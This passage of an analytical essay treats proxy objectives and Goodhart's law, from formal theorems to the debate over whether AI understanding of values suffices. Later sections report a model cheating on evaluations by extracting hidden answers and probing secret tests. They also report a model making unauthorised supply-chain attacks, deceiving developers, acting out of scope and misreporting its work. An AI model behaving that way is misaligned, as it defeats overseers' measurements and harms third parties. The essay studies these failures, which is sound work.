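Like the welfare indices, the AI Economist's reward can rise when someone dies. For the five incomes in the earlier examples, the death of the poorest person raises it from 100 to 106.7. The experiment could not expose this fault because the planner had no way to remove workers, and a worker with no coins stayed on the map. The planner also could not falsify the coin count or bribe the people who checked it. Real tax policies can have effects that the simulation leaves out. For example, a benefit cut that looks efficient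 can leave someone unable to pay for medicine.

The simulations also leave out most of what a policy could damage. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of this line of research, discusses shared resources such as fisheries, where each person gains by taking more but everyone loses if the stock collapses. In the AI Economist's world, wood and stone reappear after workers collect them, so a planner that pushes production too hard does not deplete them for the next generation.

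Like the income measures, equality × productivity ignores free time. The simulated workers were protected from overwork because they could stop when working was no longer worthwhile to them, just as the richer player in DeepMind's game could stop contributing. A planner that could force people to work would not face this limit, and forcing them would raise its score.

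## Why does optimising part of what people value damage the rest?

A system with more options than the tax planners had could sacrifice free time, clean rivers or anything else its objective leaves out. Russell expected this to happen often, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out the conditions under which it must happen.

### A shared budget

The model contains a person who wants to improve the world and a robot that does the work. The state of the world consists of *L* numbers, one for each attribute the person values, such as income, equality, health and free time. More of any attribute is always better. The person gives the robot an objective that depends on *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*.

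The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so raising any of them uses some and lowering any of them frees some. For example, land used for a park cannot also hold a factory. Each attribute also has a level it cannot fall below. The robot changes the world gradually until its score is as high as the resources allow.

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its floor. To see why, suppose the world has settled while health, which the objective omits, is still above its floor. The robot could lower health slightly and use the freed resources to raise income slightly. The score would rise, because it includes income but not health. The robot therefore had not reached the highest score, so the world could not have settled there.

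The argument works however much people value health and however small the gain in income, but only if giving up health always frees resources. In a real economy, healthy people often earn more, so a system that maximised income would keep workers fit enough to work, but it would have no such reason to look after retired people.

### An example with four attributes

Theorem 1 does not establish whether the final state is worse overall, since the gain in income might outweigh the loss of health. To show how overall value can fall, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. The value of a state is the sum of these four levels, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100.

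Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, and no level can fall below 0. The objective is revenue plus engagement.

| Point reached | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Objective | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Highest value | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Value back to where it began | 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
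| Near the end | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Because the constraint uses squares, each extra unit of an attribute requires giving up more of the others than the last unit did. At the start, giving up a little diversity adds about twice as much revenue. When all four levels are 5, the exchange is one for one. When revenue is 7 and diversity is 1, giving up a little diversity adds only a seventh as much revenue. The last step in the table raises the objective by 1 per cent and lowers the value by nearly 12 per cent.

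Anyone who watched only the objective would see steady progress. The early progress is real, so a short trial can make a faulty proxy look sound. Choosing a different pair of attributes doesn't help, because every pair ends at the same total of 14.1. Even an objective that lists three of the four attributes ends with a total of 17.3, below the starting value.

### How far the loss can go

The size of the loss depends on the floors. If a law kept diversity and well-being from falling below 4, the system would end with revenue and engagement at about 5.8 each and a total value of 19.7, up from 18.8 at the start. With a floor of 3, the total would end where it started, and any lower floor would produce a loss.

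Some attributes can fall below zero, as when a community starts to harm its members. In the version above, a negative level would use up resources, because its square is positive. Suppose instead that each unit below zero frees one more unit of the budget of 100. If diversity and well-being can fall to −14, revenue and engagement rise to 8 each and the total value is −12. If they can fall to −50, revenue and engagement reach 10 each and the total value is −80. A lower floor lets the system take more from the unlisted attributes, while each extra unit of revenue uses more of the budget than the one before.

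Theorem 2 generalises this pattern. For any level of value, however low, optimising the objective will eventually bring value down to that level or below if even one unlisted attribute has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for every objective that omits something, provided the problem meets a compactness condition: for any given amount of value, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Under this condition, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that amount.

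The condition normally holds when extra units of an attribute bring less and less benefit or take more and more resources to produce. It fails if attributes always trade at a fixed rate. Suppose the levels themselves, rather than their squares, can total at most 100. Giving up one unit of diversity then adds exactly one unit of revenue, and the value stays at 100 however lopsided the world becomes. Few things people care about work this way. For example, a tenth holiday adds less than the first, and nobody would give up their last hour of sleep for it.

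The goal sentence fits the unfavourable case fairly well, because people value extra income less as they get richer, and the sentence leaves out attributes that can fall very far.

### Holding things still, or changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to require the robot to keep every unlisted attribute at its present level. Any rise in the objective is then a rise in value, provided the objective weighs the listed attributes as people do. In the four-attribute example, however, the value can rise by only about 0.01, because the starting state already uses 99.92 of the 100 units of resource. The rule works much better when more of the resource is unused. If diversity and well-being start at 5 instead of 6.4, the robot can hold them there and raise the value from 16 to 20.

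The robot must leave many things unchanged, but nobody has listed them for it. Researchers working on impact measures try to get round this problem by limiting how much a system changes the world overall.

The other remedy is for the person to check the world at short intervals and, each time, keep the objective, replace it or switch the robot off. This is not enough by itself, because a careless robot could destroy a lot of well-being for very little revenue before the first check. The only guaranteed protection against such a robot would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which never gives up more than it needs to.

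If the robot is efficient, the person should list the attributes that currently give the most value per unit of resource. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement, where a unit of resource adds about twice as much value as it does for the other attributes. The robot then improves the world until all four levels reach 5, and the person should stop it there. The theorem guarantees improvement only close to the current state, so the robot must not change the world faster than the person can react. It must also leave the person free to change the objective.

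People may find it easier to judge what matters most at the moment than to write down everything they will ever value. But they still have to compare all the attributes, including those they leave out of the objective. They won't notice when the robot starts trading away an attribute that nobody has thought of.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state if value and costs have the usual curved shapes, though neither remedy is sure to reach it alone. In each round, the person lists the attribute that gives the most value per unit of resource and the one that gives the least, and the robot holds the others fixed. In the example, the robot first evens out revenue and diversity at about 5 each, then does the same for engagement and well-being, which brings the total value to 20. To use this method, people would need to be able to hold unlisted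 attributes fixed and to know their own priorities well.

### How much a designer would have to convey

These theorems would not apply if a designer listed every attribute, but the designer would still have to specify how much each one matters in every situation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how much information this would take. It studies objectives, such as "Make the world richer and less unequal", that score only outcomes and ignore how the system brings them about.

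They compare a system's performance with two baselines. The higher one comes from an uninformed policy, a rule for choosing actions that contains no information about the world or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which would be useless but do little damage.

The lower baseline comes from a system that knows the world perfectly and pursues an arbitrary objective. Suppose a superintelligent robot maximised a random function of its camera images. The robot would be dangerous because it would be competent enough to rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, and that world would probably contain little that anyone wants.

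Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold between the two baselines and call average performance below it catastrophic. The term therefore covers a wide range of performance. If someone set the threshold at the higher baseline, even a system slightly worse than the robot on the floor would count as a catastrophe.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the objective reveals about the designer's wishes. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys at most one bit, so a designer who answers *k* such questions can put at most *k* bits about their wishes into the objective. The mutual information is therefore a lower bound on how much the designer has to convey.

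In a simplified case of the main theorem, suppose all outcomes are divided into 1,000 equal groups, and a capable system will be able to reach only one group. The designer does not know which one when writing the objective. Because the system will choose the highest-scoring outcome in the group it can reach, the designer must make sure that a good outcome scores highest in most of the groups. This requires roughly 1,000 times as much information as doing so for one group.

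The general bound has the same form:

bits required ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the greatest chance that a capable system could bring about any one particular outcome. *D* measures the gap between the performance the designer requires and what an arbitrary objective would achieve. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between two weighted coins. The first coin lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with a probability equal to the average value under an arbitrary objective plus half that value's standard deviation.

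If those probabilities are one half and one in a million, *D* is about 9 bits. If *p* is also one in a billion, the designer must convey at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes.

Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They consider a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, where an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and logs. One such outcome might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might need millions or billions of them. The theorem does not establish these figures, which depend on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to pick one out.

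The coding agent also illustrates this kind of failure. Its objective rewards keeping power cuts rare and passing regular simulation tests. Most power cuts happen because equipment shuts itself down for protection, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger the shutdowns. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but they could not list every trick in advance.

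The theorem makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. But anyone who knows that a famine in one country is bad can infer that a famine in the country next door would be bad too. A second version of the theorem allows for such inferences by grouping outcomes into clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have equal value, and the values of different clusters are unrelated. The bound then depends on the chance of reaching a cluster.

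Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes are about equally hard to reach. That is reasonable for small clusters. But for a cluster as broad as "nobody is starving", a capable system could very probably reach at least one of its many outcomes. If every cluster were that broad, *p* would be close to 1 and the designer might need only about ten bits. The amount of information a safe objective needs therefore depends largely on how far human preferences generalise, which the theorem leaves open.

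They also prove that a less capable system can be both safe and useful, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They penalise the system for departing from the best uninformed policies, and a weaker penalty means more optimisation pressure. However few bits the designer conveys, the system does better than any uninformed policy under some objective and some level of pressure. Under very light pressure, the system only slightly favours policies that score well, and if the score contains any real information, this shifts it towards better policies on average. Some of the uninformed policies must also be better than others, or the shift would achieve nothing. The proof does not show how large the gain would be or how to find the right pressure for a real system.

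### When the measure is wrong at the extremes

An objective can also cover the right things but measure them badly. For example, a system might compare a million policies by their effect on average income. The real differences are a few per cent, but a clerk has typed three extra zeros in one policy's record. The system will choose that policy, whatever its real effect on incomes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the measure as the true goal plus an error. They represent optimisation by keeping only the options that score above a bar, and then raising the bar. The effect of raising it depends mainly on how common extreme errors are. Height has a light tail, meaning that extreme values are very rare, and no adult is three times as tall as the average. Wealth has a heavy tail, and some people have thousands of times the average.

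Suppose each option's score is its true value plus an unrelated error. If both are normally distributed and true value has four times the variance of the error, about 80 per cent of any very high score reflects true value, so raising the minimum score for selection keeps improving the result. Raising it eventually stops helping if true value is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. Once the minimum score is above 1, the chosen options have an average true value of 0.9, however much higher the minimum goes.

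The damage is worse when errors have a heavier tail than the goal, because a huge score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a very good option. For errors of this kind, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995, and few social statistics track what people care about that closely.

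Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, divide the possible results into four varieties.

| Variety | What happens as the bar rises | A case where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The measure stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error |
| Benign | The measure stops separating good options from better ones, but the goal still approaches its maximum | Normally distributed goal and error |
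| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Goal between 0 and 1, exponential error |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest when the goal is low |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had mostly assumed that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption, and in their example of the strong variety, the worst options have the largest errors. If an error twice as large is four times as rare, doubling the bar cuts the expected value of the goal to a quarter; if it is sixteen times as rare, the expected value falls to a sixteenth. In this example, rarer extreme errors make the fall steeper because a very large error is then stronger evidence that the option is bad.

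Errors in economic statistics could easily follow this pattern. A government has more reason to falsify its income figures when people are doing badly. A system that searches for the highest reported income would then tend to find the places where reported and actual income differ most.

Developers currently train language models using reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which answers people will prefer. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The outcome depends heavily on the reward model's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that loosening the penalty can bring unlimited real benefit if these errors have light tails. If the errors have heavy tails, some systems can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they measured appeared to have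 light-tailed errors, which is encouraging, but they warn that future sources of reward may not, since heavy tails are common in the world.

### How well the theorems describe real systems

The results on unlisted attributes and on information both assume a system that gets the highest possible score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) explains why training does not produce such a system. A network of limited size cannot represent every possible rule, its training data are only a sample of the world, and engineers stop training before it has found the best rule it could represent.

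Imperfect optimisation sometimes helps. In the recommendation example, a system that stops before revenue and engagement reach 6.4 leaves people better off than they were at the start. But training errors can also make a system pursue something other than its objective, which widens the gap between what it does and what people want.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can work out in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm, because a designer would have to write down the true goal, and anyone who could do that would not need a proxy. This is a good reason not to rely on a calculated stopping point. People can still watch the results, and they often recognise harm that they could not have specified beforehand. Maier and colleagues also consider the strong variety of Goodhart's law a plausible default for general-purpose AI. That depends on errors having heavier tails than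 the goal, but measurements by Kwa and colleagues suggest that they did not in the reward models tested.

Milder versions of the problem appear in systems that are far from perfect optimisers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reward model combines truthfulness, tone and safety into one number, so a valid proof and an invented argument can get the same score. Longer and more flattering answers tend to score well, so training makes language models wordier and more inclined to agree with the user. Maier and colleagues cite reasoning models that were told to beat a chess program and, after inferring that they could not win by legal play, often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. These cases show systems exploiting gaps in an objective, but not the unlimited losses of Theorem 2, which would require much more control over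 the world.

The assumption of a fixed objective fits an AI that someone tells once to make the world richer and less unequal and then leaves to work for decades, but it is a poor fit for a chatbot whose developers revise its training every few months. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover objectives that people keep updating. They add that many systems stop learning before release and do not explicitly optimise any objective in use, though they might still behave as if they did.

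It is also unclear how much designers have already conveyed. The text used to train a large language model runs to terabytes, and much of it describes what people want, fear and regret. That would be more than enough if a safe objective needed 1.1 gigabytes, but far too little if it needed millions of terabytes. The volume of text also overstates how much it reveals about human values, because it includes many things like timetables and parts catalogues. And information counts towards the bound only if it shapes the objective. A system could learn from this text exactly how much people value their free time and still have an objective that gives free time no weight.

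Armstrong has replied to such arguments in later posts on Goodhart's law. He argues that designers usually know something about how their objective might be wrong, and that including this uncertainty in the objective can reduce the damage. Suppose the designers in the recommendation example are sure that revenue and engagement matter, and think diversity and well-being each have an even chance of mattering. If they tell the system to maximise expected value, it gives diversity and well-being half weight, and ends with revenue and engagement at about 6.3 each and diversity and well-being at about 3.2 each. If all four do matter, the total value is 19.0, slightly better than at the start and much better than the 14.1 from leaving two of them out.

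The improvement depends on how likely the designers think it is that the doubtful attributes matter. If they put the chance at one in ten, the value ends at only 15.5. The improvement also depends on each further gain in revenue or engagement requiring a larger sacrifice of other attributes. If attributes traded at a fixed one-for-one rate, the system would still put everything into the two it was sure about. Even with uncertainty, the system gives no weight to an attribute the designers never considered, and drives it to its floor.

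## Would an AI that understands the sentence do what was meant?

Designers no longer have to think of every missing attribute by themselves. A current chatbot, if asked whether a government could make the world richer and less unequal by letting its poorest citizens die, will answer that nobody means that. If asked what else a policy should protect, it will mention things like health, privacy and free time. If machines understand the goal sentence this well, giving them that goal may be much less dangerous than it looked in 2017.

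In the Munk debate on AI risk, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell objected to the story of an AI that is asked to fix climate change and eliminates human beings because they produce the carbon emissions. As *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023) recounts, she considered it a fallacy to think that a machine could be smarter than people in every respect and still not understand why they had asked. The usual reply in AI alignment is that a machine's actions depend on its goals, and it can understand a request without having the goal of fulfilling it.

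### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Matthew Barnett made the case in more detail in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), directing it at Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He discusses value specification, the problem of producing a function that rates how good any outcome is, accurately enough for a system to optimise the function safely. He distinguishes this from an AI merely understanding what people value, because such an AI could lie about it or stay silent, which would give its designers nothing to work with.

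Barnett argued that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released that March, was well on the way to solving this problem. It could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, at least in text, and it generally did what users intended even when that differed from the literal meaning of their words. He expected that designers would soon be able to ask such a model how good an outcome is and use its answer as the outcome's value. A designer could then replace mean × (1 − Gini) with the model's rating of each possible world. The model would give the death of the poorest person a low rating without a special clause about deaths.

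He claimed that people at the institute had expected two hard problems, specifying what people value and getting an AI to pursue it, and that the first had turned out easier than they expected. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that a good rating function would make another system care about them.

### What the older warnings meant

Yudkowsky and his colleagues replied that Barnett had misread them, so part of the dispute is about what they originally claimed. Barnett cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, also of the institute, about the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was a fault in the specification: the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. In a 2016 paper, Soares had written that safely extracting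 preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's post that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would find it hard to predict what people approve of. On his account, the complexity of wishes matters because designers have only unreliable ways of putting any particular thing into an AI's preferences, and a complicated thing is harder to put there than a simple one. He compared progress in prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need good bearings, but better ones are no reason to expect it to work.

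Rob Bensinger, another member of the institute, had made a related argument in his essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. Programmers write an AI's first objective while they understand human values poorly. The AI may later understand those values perfectly, but it will still act on the old objective. The programmers can't simply tell it to switch to better values once it understands them, because they would have to code that instruction with the same poor understanding. Barnett reads the essay as support for his side, since the AI in it exactly follows a flawed objective.

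I think both sides are partly right about the history. The broom story treats specification as a serious difficulty, and Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to become so good with language so early. But no one at the institute says, in the passages Barnett quotes, that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and Barnett himself says they never thought it would.

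The expected order of events changed in between. As *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* explains, early writers assumed that an AI might improve so quickly and unpredictably that its designers would have to set its goals before it learned anything. Its later understanding would then come too late to help. Language models learn at a fairly predictable pace, so developers can stop training once a model understands a good deal about people but is not yet dangerous, and then work on its goals.

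### Knowing the answer and acting on it

In the discussion of Barnett's post, one participant summed up Barnett's position as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what's good. Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A critic replied that a program to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Another participant objected that a stranger lacks the context for a decision and is far slower than the AI, whereas a language model built into the AI could draw on everything the AI knows at every step. This is a good reply to the critic's comparison, but the program still has to make the system act on the answer it receives.

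A more technical objection is that understanding a goal does not ensure that training will select it. As a system learns more about the world, every goal becomes easier for it to represent, including goals nobody wanted. Suppose a model has learned both what "helping people" means and what "getting high marks from the people who grade my answers" means. Either goal would lead to nearly the same behaviour during training. Training tends to produce whichever goal is simpler for the network to learn, and that may be the second one even if the model understands human values well.

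In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might merely predict human morality while having different goals. He finds this less plausible than the simpler explanation that its good behaviour generalises, as other things models learn often do. He adds that success with GPT-4 does not immediately imply that machines smarter than people will be easy to align.

The distinction between predicting and wanting may hardly matter for a chatbot. If it predicts the answer a considerate person would give, it has also given that answer, and people who asked for advice have what they need. But an agent, a system that carries out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line, may know which action its user would approve of and still take another that finishes the job faster.

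Some researchers hope to close the gap by directing a system's goals at concepts it has already learned. The most common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. A fairly small number of comparisons can have a large effect because the model already has concepts such as politeness and honesty. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* also describes a plan by the researcher Steve Byrnes for a system whose decisions depend on a critic, a component that rates its thoughts and plans. Designers would get the system to think about human flourishing, see which parts of the network become active, and set the critic to rate that activity highly. The system should then favour plans that it associates with flourishing.

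A simpler plan is to write the goal in plain language and build an agent that follows it. Here, that would mean putting "make the world richer and less unequal" in the agent's instructions and relying on its understanding for everything else. The post concedes that these methods would at first produce only loose alignment, and it leaves open whether that alignment would survive further learning or unfamiliar situations. The plan also assumes that agents reliably do what they understand their instructions to mean. Developers and outside testers now have some evidence on that assumption.

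### Cheating on programming tasks

Reward hacking is the name for behaviour that raises the score used in training while doing worse at the real task. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap for a request *x* and a response *y* as

Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r*\*(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*),

where *r*\* is the true value of the response and *r̃* is the score it receives. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts a model towards responses with a high *r̃* and a lower *r*\*.

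Developers often train coding models using unit tests, which are short automatic checks that a program gives the right results. A program can pass by solving the problem or by copying the expected results from a hidden file. If copying works often enough, training will encourage it, even in a model that could explain which program the user wanted.

Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking by what the model exploits. The table's last column gives an equivalent for a system rewarded for making the world richer and less unequal.

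| What the system exploits | Example in language models | Equivalent for the goal sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features that score well | Long or flattering answers | A polished report on falling poverty |
| Steps that nobody checks | A correct answer with invented reasoning | A higher income figure with no real survey behind it |
| The judge | Playing on the biases of the model that grades it | Telling auditors what they like to hear |
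| Tests, logs and tools | Rewriting the tests | Editing the income records |

The system could do any of these things while understanding the goal. To edit income records convincingly, for example, it would need a fairly good idea of what the auditors hope to find.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set-up of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day. METR had difficulty deciding how to count runs in which the model cheated by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate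 submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

| How METR counts cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

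The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. After excluding the cheating runs, METR had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

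The model was capable. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the model scored 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, just ahead of GPT-5.5 on 88.0. OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges that the model sometimes cheats on tasks.

The model may have cheated without recognising that it was breaking a rule. METR believes that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats, so some of these runs may reflect unclear rules. Extracting a hidden answer is harder to explain as an honest misreading of a request to solve a problem. METR was also not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, although METR says this changed none of its conclusions. METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, but warned that later models with fewer visible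 faults might just be better at hiding them.

### Going beyond what the user authorised

Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute come closer to showing a model that understands its instructions and acts against them. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its public release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. Such an attack involves tampering with software that other people rely on. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive the developers of open-source programs and tried to add malicious code to their software.

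In some runs, Astra attacked unlisted targets even though the instructions stated that anything not listed as in scope was outside the authorised environment. It sometimes concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The second reason was plainly wrong in runs where the instructions had ruled out everything unlisted.

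This supports Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing what people want and acting on it. It gives less support to his point about the complexity of human values, because "Attack only the systems on this list" is a simple instruction that depends very little on those values. If a model breaks this rule, making the rule more precise is unlikely to fix the problem.

The results call for caution because everything took place in a simulation, OpenAI's standard safeguards were off, and Astra may have behaved differently if it suspected that nothing was real. Astra also did not complete such an attack in about seven runs out of ten. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.5, which the institute had tested on a smaller set of exercises, completed none. The older models may have been more obedient, but they may also have been less skilled at the attack.

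On 28 September 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had meant to add it to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In an interview reported in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also had a problem with what OpenAI calls scope authorisation, in that it would go ahead with a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on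 how it reported its work to users.

The decision also counts against the most pessimistic reading of this evidence. OpenAI's staff found the fault before release and withheld the model, which suggests that tests can catch at least some systems that understand their instructions but don't follow them. The staff could find the fault because it appeared in tasks small enough for people to review.

### When should an agent ask?

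Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, where the model gives up at the first obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. An assistant gets little done if it stops to ask about every uncertainty, but if it never asks, it will sometimes do things its user would not have allowed.

Richard Loosemore, who apparently coined the phrase "fallacy of dumb superintelligence", proposed a middle course. *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* reports his view that programmers could plausibly build an AI that infers people's intentions and checks with them when a plan would probably go against those intentions. Similarly, a repair crew chooses its own tools but asks before closing a road.

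This is much harder with the goal sentence than with a bridge repair. An agent pursuing the goal would have to ask whether "the world" includes people not yet born, and whether a rise in average income can make up for a loss to the poorest. Almost every policy would raise new questions like these, and the work never finishes. An agent trained to be persistent would be under constant pressure to settle some of them itself. It could then use Astra's excuse, that nobody had explicitly forbidden the action, to justify almost anything, because the goal sentence contains no prohibitions.

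### Choosing among the possible readings

Even an obedient agent would need to know which reading of the sentence to follow. The policy that doubles the richest person's income and slightly cuts the poorest person's is an improvement by Sen's index but a loss by Atkinson's measure if ε is 2. A language model can explain this clearly and can probably identify which groups of voters would favour the policy. But it can't discover the user's intended value of ε, because most users have never had one in mind.

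The model could instead pick a reading for the user. Its choice would depend on the text it learned from and how its developers trained it, and neither gives it any authority to settle a political disagreement. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post joked that the short program might ask GPT what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks is good. A company that trains a model to prefer one balance between growth and equality does make that choice for everyone who uses the model.

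Language models help more with readings that almost nobody holds. No political party means "kill the poor" or "leave poor households out of the survey", and a model that rules these out removes some of the worst results that the formulas allow. This improves on Sen's index, at least as long as nobody searches very hard for outcomes that the model misjudges.

### Optimising against a model's judgement

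Barnett's proposal uses the model's ratings as an objective. The more plans a system searches for the highest rating, the more likely it is to choose one the model has misjudged, even if the model's understanding stays the same. Suppose the model misjudges one plan in a million, giving a disastrous plan a higher rating than any good one. A minister who asks it to compare ten plans has about one chance in 100,000 of coming across such a plan. A system that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand of them, and will choose one, because they have the highest ratings.

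Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better-than-human moral judgement from the function, and fairly reads Yudkowsky's essay on wishes as asking only for the judgements the wisher would make. But an ordinary person's judgement would also be a poor objective for a very strong optimiser. People make mistakes too, and they have never had to judge a billion plans from a system that favours the ones they overrate.

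A case in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* applies directly to ratings and approval. The Outcome Pump has a button that its owner can press if he regrets the result, which seems to let the device use his full judgement without any of it being written down. The device strongly avoids futures in which anyone presses the button. In the story, a burning beam kills the owner as he reaches for it, and this future scores very well because nobody pressed the button. Similarly, a system that aims to avoid complaints about its economic policy could either improve the policy or stop people from complaining.

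Supporters of current methods can reply that nothing like this happens when a language model directs a robot to fill a cauldron. Developers already use ordinary training to get systems to carry out limited tasks, without writing down a complete ranking of possible worlds. In the exchange under Barnett's post, one participant put this reply to a defender of the institute's position and suggested that the defender's best answer would be to predict that ordinary training will stop working once systems make plans that people cannot supervise. The evidence from 2026 does not settle this. METR and the AI Security Institute could still tell when a model had cheated or left its scope, because they knew the rules of each exercise and could examine what the model did. Nobody could check a thirty-year plan for the world economy that way.

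## How can the sentence be read as a change to the present world?

Armstrong's 2017 post treats "make the world richer and less unequal" as a request for this world with a few things changed. Similarly, when someone asks a builder for "the same kitchen, but with a bigger window", the builder leaves the pipes alone even though nobody mentioned them. People may be able to check a short list of changes like this, even though they cannot check a whole future world. The kitchen's owner would struggle to recognise it from a complete list of its screws, wires and pipe joints.

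### The parts of the construction

Let *w* stand for the present world and *ω* (omega) for any other possible world. Armstrong starts with an accuracy test,

A(*h*, *s*, *w*, *ω*),

which is either true or false. Here *h* is a particular person at a particular time and place, and *s* is a description in words. The test is true when *s* gives that person an accurate understanding of how *ω* differs from *w*. Suppose that in *ω* a new tax on restaurants pays for free school lunches, and half the restaurants close. "Children get free lunches" is a true statement, but anyone who heard only that would misunderstand the change, so A is false. Armstrong simply assumes that a good enough test exists, and everything else depends on it.

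He then replaces each world with a model, *M*(*ω*), a list of variables. Each variable *xᵢ* has a plain description *sᵢ*, such as "what people earn on average". The variables must matter to people, judging by their descriptions, so "human happiness" is a better candidate than "electron density of Saturn".

The descriptions must also be understandable. To test them, take a world whose model almost matches the model of our own, apart from a small set *I* of variables. Give the person the descriptions of those variables, with their present and new values, and nothing else. The descriptions are understandable if

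A(*h*, {*sᵢ*, *M*(*w*)ᵢ, *M*(*ω*)ᵢ for every *i* in *I*}, *w*, *ω*) is true.

If only mean income changes, telling the person "average earnings are 40 now and 80 then" should be enough to explain how the two worlds differ.

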